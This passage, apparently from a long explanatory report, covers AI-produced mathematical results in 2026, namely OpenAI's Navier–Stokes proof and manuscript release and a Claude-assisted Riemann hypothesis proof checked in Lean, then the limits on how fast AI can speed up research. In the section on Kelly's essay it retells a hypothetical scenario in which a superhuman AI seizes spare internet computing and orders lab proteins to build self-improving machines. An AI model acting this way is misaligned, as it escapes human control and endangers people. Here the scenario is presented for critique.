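- Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published a method that nearly worked.

The rumour was also partly wrong, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, which is not a Millennium problem. OpenAI says the rumour did not determine which version to try, since separate groups received all four versions.

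The number of agents does not show that the problem required so many. Suppose each agent worked independently and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. Ten thousand agents would have a 63 percent chance of success, and 100 agents only a 1 percent chance. But if each agent had a 1 percent chance, 500 agents would have a more than 99 percent chance of success, and the other 9,500 would be unnecessary. A single success is consistent with either case. The agents also shared their work, so the real relationship between their number and the chance of success could be quite different.

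The other problems are weak evidence against the idea that this model can solve any problem given enough computing. The agents generated 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the Euler problem, without solving another Millennium problem. However, OpenAI moved agents away from those problems after the Euler result, so those problems never received as much effort as Navier–Stokes.

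To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with fewer agents, with an older model, and without the Euler proof, but its account describes only one run. Removing the published method from what the model has learned would also be hard. OpenAI could train a model on papers from before 2021, but that would be expensive, and the new model might differ in other ways.

### The priority dispute

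Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's results late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the two described their work as a personal collaboration. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress in the previous week and had adopted the same method to solve the full problem. He also said OpenAI might have benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done with its models, though he did not know whether it had used their data.

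OpenAI says it began work after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the pair. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, or that anyone looked up their user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair came first on the Euler equations with a force, and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

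Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the unforced Euler problem by completely different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's denial, because they cannot inspect the training data. If the pair's drafts did help train the model, some of what looks like better reasoning would have come from newly available information.

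Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said that it would have been nice to finish the work themselves but that he was happy for Buckmaster.

### What others have done with the proof

The Lean check is strong evidence that OpenAI's 166-page argument is correct. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the Clay Institute's question, which is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Other mathematicians soon built on the argument in two papers that cite OpenAI's manuscript. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), released in September, constructs solutions that repeat a similar pattern at smaller and smaller scales. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), released in November, uses rapidly oscillating pulses to correct the remaining error.

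Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, used OpenAI's solution to show that near any smooth flow there is another that starts with the same velocity but blows up. They first adjusted the original flow to make the fluid motionless in a small region, then put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. The two motions do not overlap, so neither disturbs the other.

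The extra force can be very small in total. If we make the vortex 100 times narrower, its force becomes a million times stronger, but it acts on a millionth of the volume for a ten-thousandth of the time. We can measure the total by adding up the square of the force over space, taking the square root, and adding up the result over time. By this measure, the force becomes ten times smaller, since √(10¹² × 10⁻⁶) × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1. It can grow instead under measures that give more weight to fine detail, and Cao and colleagues found exactly where shrinking changes to growth. Their theorem extends OpenAI's result but depends on its proof, so it is not an independent check.

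The Clay Institute has stricter requirements. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, remain there for at least two years, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### One prompt to one agent

A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from what it describes as the same internal model. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems during an evaluation, according to the accompanying public file repository, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences, and other proofs of that result.

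The results cover many fields. Besides the matrix multiplication bound and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, they include claims about the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is related to the finite field problem described earlier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. The manuscripts include no claimed solution to any of the five remaining Millennium problems.

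According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Most results followed one fixed procedure, but the exceptions include the Riemann result, whose text a person edited for readability, and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

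The average October result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while Navier–Stokes took at most 880,000 agent-hours. If an hour of each used the same amount of computation, Navier–Stokes would have taken up to about 300,000 times as much as the average October result. Even three hours on each of the 4,000 problems would total only 12,000 hours. But OpenAI has not published a conversion between the two kinds of hour, and its three-hour average covers only the results, so failed attempts may have taken longer.

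If OpenAI's description is accurate, the October results are better evidence than the Navier–Stokes run for the effect of a stronger model, because a single agent working for a few hours gains little from scale. Some of the results are solutions to problems on Epoch AI's list that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve, though under different conditions. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

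### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

Dividing the 372 families of published results by the 4,000 problems posed gives 9.3 percent, which doesn't measure the share of problems solved. One family might answer several problems, and some families contain only partial progress.

OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times. If the model solved another 400 minor problems, its success rate would be about twice as high. The rate would be lower if some of the published proofs are wrong or the results were already known, as many apparent solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be. Counting only results with Lean proofs would give a rate of about 4 percent, if each family has one main result, but that would be too strict because many results without a Lean proof are probably correct.

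We also need to know how many attempts the model made at each problem. One attempt with a 9.3 percent chance of success gives the same expected number of successes as ten attempts with a chance of slightly under 1 percent each. The successful attempt used a single prompt, but the same prompt may have failed in earlier attempts. If it did, the three-hour average would understate how much computing a result takes, as the figure for OpenAI's August results did.

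The choice of problems matters too. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on The New York Times, reports that OpenAI built new test sets of unsolved problems after its models had mastered school-competition questions. But some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

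If a model poses its own questions, it can choose ones it is likely to be able to answer with its methods. The results can still be new and useful, but the success rate would not show how well the model does on problems that people choose. Asking good questions is also part of research, and a list of solved problems does not measure that skill.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Researchers could then compare them with the successes, or try them again with later models. OpenAI published how many problems the model attempted, along with summaries of its reasoning for ten families. It did not publish the prompts, the computing time for each problem, or the model's name, and it has not released the model.

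### Lean proofs, corrections and withdrawals

Reports disagree about how much of the collection has a computer-checked proof. The clearest figure, about 42 percent of the main results, comes from the repository, according to both Infobae and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That would be about 156 results if each family has one main result. Infobae still used the figure on 29 November, although OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs.

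Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites Retraction Watch, which quoted a company representative as saying that about half of the results came out without full verification. This seems to conflict with the repository's figure of 42 percent with a Lean proof, which leaves 58 percent without one. But "full verification" may include other kinds of checking, and the representative may have been counting something other than main results. The repository's figure is the better one for Lean proofs, though it does not mean that 42 percent of the manuscripts have one, since a family can contain several manuscripts.

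On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts with the sign error, leaving 719. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. The repository keeps the earlier versions, so anyone can see what changed.

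Three withdrawals in 722 is a rate of 0.4 percent, but the error rate could be higher because nobody has checked all the others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions. The best-checked result in the collection is probably the matrix multiplication bound, which other groups have proved again.

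Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae. We can infer little about the whole collection from such a small sample of one field, but it shows why the overall percentage may be a poor guide to any one subject.

### Reading 719 manuscripts

An expert who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years to read them all. Experts can divide the work, but each manuscript needs a reader who knows its field. Some are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some as AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and would have rejected it if a journal had sent it to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University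 of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

When Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, the model dismissed it as a serious hallucination, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). This is weak evidence against the result, because a less capable model may reject a correct proof it cannot follow. A Lean proof would be far more informative about whether the result is correct.

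Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have published the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have delayed more than half of the main results, but given mathematicians a smaller collection to study and avoided publishing the three manuscripts with the sign error. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the results.

Some mathematicians were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began a new era for mathematics and considered it more important than the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the Riemann result would certainly receive a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields medallists published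 an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that it helped set up after the Navier–Stokes dispute. The panel has not endorsed the results, although Engadget reported that it had confirmed them. The panel called the release the beginning of the work of understanding the results. On 29 September, it had asked companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs, and said it did not approve of testing closed models on advanced mathematical problems.

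The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the panel worries companies with private models could get far ahead of everyone else and shut mathematicians out of their own subject. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It rejected the claim that the release had advanced mathematics because it considers human understanding the aim of the subject, an objection that would hold even if every proof passed a Lean check.

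## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof too long for a person to write

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on the Euler equations, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could write or read. Within five days, Claude and a group of Anthropic researchers had reduced it to 76,000 lines.

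### Primes and zeros

For any number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, which is why the function contains information about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers a + bi, where a is the real part and b is the height. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2, which would put these zeros on one vertical line, called the critical line.

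The positions of the zeta function's zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, which is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error up to x can't grow much faster than √x, and at a trillion it can't exceed about 1.1 million. A zero with a real part of 3/4 would eventually cause errors of around x^(3/4), which is a thousand times larger than √x when x is a trillion.

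### Checking trillions of zeros

Mathematicians have long used computers to test the hypothesis. On the critical line, a rescaled version of the zeta function takes only real values and normally changes sign at each zero. A program counts the sign changes up to a chosen height, and a formula gives the total number of zeros up to that height, on or off the line. If the two numbers agree, every zero in that range is on the line.

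In 1986 Jan van de Lune, Herman te Riele and Dik Winter reported that the first 1.5 billion zeros pass this test. In 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian extended the check to a height of about 3 × 10¹², which covers roughly 12 trillion zeros, or 8,000 times as many. A faster computer can check more zeros, and finding a single one off the line would disprove the hypothesis. But there are infinitely many zeros, so no amount of checking can prove it.

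A long run of successes can also be misleading. The standard estimate of the number of primes is too high in every range where anyone has counted them. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often, and the first such case is probably near 10³¹⁶.

Counting primes would be an even worse way to find a stray zero. Suppose one had a real part of 3/4 and a height of 10¹³, about three times as high as Platt and Trudgian went. Its effect on the number of primes up to x would be roughly x^(3/4) divided by its height, while that of the lowest zero on the line is roughly √x divided by 14. The stray zero would have the larger effect only when x exceeded about 10⁴⁷.

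### Partial results in August and October

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove are on the line. Raising that share doesn't necessarily lead to a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros and even a share of 100 percent could leave exceptions. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

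On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as part of its large release. This statement, weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, says that every zero's real part is at most some fixed number below 1. Earlier results had ruled out zeros near the edge of the possible range, but the region they covered narrowed as the imaginary part grew. A fixed limit of 0.9, for example, would keep the error in estimates of the number of primes up to x to about x^0.9.

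Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. But researchers who studied OpenAI's 199-page paper recognised many of the ideas. Keating said the paper uses things people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The unit-distance proof also combined familiar ideas.

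### A chain of theta lifts

Alpöge's note includes a timeline, compiled by Claude, from 6 October to 16 November. The first entry is the "Stepanov determinant", which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* describes as an OpenAI announcement. If so, the work started from an idea OpenAI published that same day. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the pair tried several approaches in October and made the key advance on 15 November by combining several methods.

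The name refers to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simpler proof of a related result that André Weil had proved around 1940. There, polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and the goal is to prove an upper limit on how many solutions an equation has. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions.

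Derivatives make repeated roots manageable. For example, (x − 2)² and its derivative, 2(x − 2), are both zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Stepanov's method does not carry over directly.

Alpöge says he guided the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem in which two ideas had already worked together. This led the pair to consider a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries, and each lift serves the same purpose as one repetition of a root. Claude suggested using about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says Claude made tens of comparably striking contributions.

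His account may contain mistakes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 1,048,576, so if another argument shows that it is below a million, no such number exists.

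The work took about six weeks, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how much computing it used. BBC News Türkçe's *Clay Enstitüsü, yapay zeka destekli Riemann çözüm iddiasında ödül kararını veremedi* gives an estimate that AI companies have spent tens of millions of dollars on prize problems of this kind, but the estimate is not specific to this proof.

### Who checked it

On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, endorsed a statement certifying the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers had run several independently written proof checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The volunteers also exported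 the argument to a file that could not run code, in case the original contained malicious code.

As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, someone had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original problem. This was easier for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. That statement came more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

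Andrew Sutherland, who had asked for more openness about OpenAI's October results, checked the proof himself. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three.

Sutherland's checks also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes divide into groups, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. But unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover every kind of L-function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced an extension to some further functions. Its Lean code assumes three outside theorems without proof, and as of 1 December nobody had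 confirmed that the code states them correctly.

On the day of the announcement, a self-described physics graduate student claimed to have found a serious flaw in the proof, and many AI sceptics shared her posts. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the proof has held up with experts. The evidence that it is correct is therefore very strong, and better than the evidence for most of OpenAI's October results.

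### From 17 million lines to 76,000

If Claude wrote all 17.4 million lines between 6 October and 20 November, it averaged about 4.5 lines a second. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". On 23 November he apologised for writing that a version in ordinary language had reached more than 250,000 pages, and said that the page count was a joke.

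Volunteers who had already tried to shorten the code found that the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of it, or about 1.1 million lines. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Automatically deleting everything the main theorems did not use removed only about 8 percent of the code, and the result never compiled, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

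On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, for which Claude wrote all the code. Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, then condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that avoids the original's material on Vandiver's conjecture, another question in number theory. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors.

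Several people are also writing the proof out in ordinary mathematical language. If a person can write 200 lines of working Lean or ten pages of text a day, the versions compare as follows:

| Version | Length | Time for one person to write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | 240 years |
| Readable Lean version | about 300,000 lines | 4 years |
| Compact Lean version | about 76,000 lines | 1 year |
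| Account by the project rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | 6 months |
| Account by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | 4 months |

The figures for the two shorter Lean versions leave out comments and blank lines. The times cover only writing down a known proof. AI did much of the work on the two written accounts, and no one has independently reviewed either in full. A draft by Rubinstein is only 265 pages long but still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results (Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026)).

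### The prize and a rival proof

The Clay Institute offers $1 million for this problem too, under the same rules as for Navier–Stokes. On 22 November its website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because the institute wrote its rules before AI could do such work.

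Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a different proof, about 940 pages long, that mathematician Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. He says that it is incomplete and that Alpöge's announcement prompted its release (Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* adds that several people have since used AI to find possible problems in it. The manuscript does not count as a second proof until Masullo resolves them.

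Length is a poor guide to whether a proof is right. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of the 20th century, presented a five-page paper in which he claimed to prove the hypothesis. Daniel Litt, who later checked the unit-distance proof, called Atiyah's proof "incorrect, or at best far from complete", according to Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*.

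### Correct, but not yet understood

Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the result, says mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". The fastest checker took three minutes, but people may need months or years to understand the argument.

Some benefits of the proof do not require understanding it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that the hypothesis, or its generalised form, is true. If the Lean check is right, the theorems that rely only on what Alpöge proved no longer need that assumption.

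Other benefits require people to understand the proof. A Lean check does not show which steps matter or where else they might be useful. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London says that mathematicians who understand the proof might use it to develop new fields and conjectures. Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, like a Rosetta Stone (International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

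### Speed or the choice of route

The compact version of the proof undermines the argument that speed was decisive. Nobody could have written the original's 17 million lines by hand, but one person could write the compact version's 76,000 lines in about a year, and a team could do it sooner. Mathematicians have also written proofs longer than this. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors.

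But as in the 20-step search, the length of a solution doesn't show how much work it took to find. Speed may have mattered most for testing routes. A mathematician who thought of using √X theta lifts might have needed years to build the tools to test the idea. At two years per route, a person could test about 20 in a career, and might reasonably avoid the strangest ones. A solver that needs only two weeks per route has time to try those too.

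Other evidence suggests that the choice of route mattered. Computers became vastly faster after the 1980s without producing a proof, and an unreleased Claude model failed in August. Three months later, the pair could draw on OpenAI's October work, and Alpöge had chosen a promising setting. But Anthropic may also have used a better model or more computing in the autumn. To separate these causes, researchers could give the August model the October papers and Alpöge's starting point, and give the later model only the original question.

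How much speed mattered also depends on how the pair tested Claude's suggestions. Suppose the proof needed 20 of them, each chosen from ten plausible options. If Claude could tell at each stage whether an option had worked, it needed at most 200 tests, which a fast computer could run quickly. If nothing showed whether a choice was right until all 20 were in place, there were 10²⁰ combinations, and finding the right one would have required very good guidance. The real proof probably falls between the two, but Alpöge's note does not say how many suggestions failed.

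Many mathematicians had expected a proof to require new theory. In March 2026 Tao said it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two seemingly unrelated areas (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof Rubinstein describes fits the second possibility, since it connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, both of which mathematicians have studied for more than a century.

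Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof. That is compatible with a timeline that begins with an OpenAI result, because a proof can start from one idea and get most of its content elsewhere. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a deep conceptual advance and how much uses existing techniques.

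A short version that experts can read would help to answer this. If almost every step were standard, with a few unexpected choices such as the √X chain, the proof would be easy to reconstruct from a few hints, in Gowers's sense. That would suggest that the hypothesis could have been proved with existing mathematics and that people had missed how to do it. If the argument still depended on unfamiliar concepts even after being simplified as far as possible, that would be evidence that Claude can build theory as well as combine known results.

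Even then, a short proof would not show how much speed contributed, because simplifying a proof removes the failed attempts and detours that led to it. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish the record of the six weeks, including the approaches Claude tried and abandoned.

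## Research that waits for experiments

Mathematicians could confirm the Riemann proof within days because programs checked every step. Most scientists can't check their ideas this way. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow before learning whether an idea works, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

*Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, takes its title from his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly was responding to a scenario in which the first AI smarter than people takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it solves protein folding for artificial proteins. It then orders the proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later it has the parts for a microscopic machine that can build better ones. Kelly imagines such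 an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and expects little to happen the next day.

Kelly argues that thinking is only part of science, and maybe a small part. Someone who read every paper on ageing still could not work out how cells age, because nobody has collected enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A program can simulate a cell at many times its real speed, but researchers still have to compare the simulation with living cells. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery and to produce questions that people would not ask. He doubts only that the results would come almost at once.

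Old data can contain answers that nobody has noticed, as Swanson's work on fish oil showed, so the claim about physicists is too strong. Part of the scenario has come true. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, though it was trained on decades of laboratory measurements.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tries to estimate how much faster research could go. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in a high estimate, but he has also worked as a biologist. He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies. He lists five things that would still limit it:

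| Limit | Example | What might loosen it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Lack of data | particle physicists have more theories than they can test | a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | very little |
| Human constraints | legal requirements for clinical trials | a better trial system |
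| Physical laws | nothing travels faster than light | nothing |

Kelly and Amodei agree that experiments take time and that intelligence cannot make up for missing data, but they disagree about how much of that time is unavoidable. Amodei expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not everything works the first time.

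Amodei bases the tenfold figure on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

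CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems that greater intelligence would speed up discovery. In the 1980s biologists had found only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and experiments did not confirm until 2007 that these were part of an immune system. A cleverer biologist might have guessed this earlier, but would still have needed to test the guess. A scientist's repeated success can also come from a well-funded laboratory rather than from greater intelligence.

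### How waiting limits the gain from speed

Suppose a project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 70 of them thinking, writing code and analysing results, and 30 waiting for experiments. If they work k times as fast but the experiments take just as long, the project takes 30 + 70/k days. This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of the steps that have to run in sequence. The project takes at least 30 days however fast they work, so it can become at most about 3.3 times as fast.

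The usual reply is that better judgement can reduce the number of experiments. If the researchers need only half as many, and the waiting falls by half, the same project takes:

| Speed of thinking | Same experiments | Half the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 days | 85 days |
| 10 times faster | 37 days | 22 days |
| 100 times faster | 31 days | 16 days |
| Unlimited | 30 days | 15 days |

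The faster a solver thinks, the larger the share of total time it saves by choosing experiments well. Halving the experiments saves 15 percent of the total time at normal speed, but nearly half when thinking takes almost no time. Even a solver with unlimited speed would have to eliminate two thirds of the waiting to finish this project in 10 days, which would match Amodei's tenfold estimate.

A clever experimental design can sometimes greatly shorten the wait. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and each test takes a week. Testing one sample at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. Instead, we can number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and mix ten batches. The first batch contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If we test all ten batches at the same time, the positive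 results show which digits of the infected sample's number are 1, so we can identify it in one week.

No design could work with only nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. Intelligence can therefore replace most, but not all, of the tests in this example. The method also requires samples that can be mixed, so it doesn't work when the test subjects are 1,000 patients.

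A laboratory with 1,000 testing machines could finish in a week without clever experimental design, so better judgement can replace equipment as well as time. The central question in AI research is whether judgement can replace equipment in this way.

### Can researchers replace chips?

An experiment in AI research usually means changing the way a model learns, training it, and seeing whether it does better. The experiments are programs, so researchers wait for chips rather than for something to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and nearly all the rest on experiments.

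Large training runs also take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If every new generation of models had to wait for a run that long, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers thought. Companies can partly avoid this wait by training an existing model further, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much improvement that can bring.

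Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. They assumed that research effort depends on computing K and labour L by the formula

(γKᵃ + (1 − γ)Lᵃ)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight given to computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). If σ is exactly 1/2 and computing stays fixed, it reduces to Amdahl's law. For example, with a γ of 0.3 and no extra computing, research effort grows as follows:

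| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 6.6 | 58 | no limit |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy more computing per employee. If σ is 2, a 10 percent rise in relative wages leads to about 21 percent more computing per employee, while if σ is 0, the amount per employee doesn't change.

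Their estimate of σ depended heavily on how they measured computing. When they counted it in ordinary units, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing. When they counted how many experiments near the size of its largest models each company could run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

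Computing became cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. When people spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it in place of something else, but when the share grows as the price rises, they probably can't do without it.

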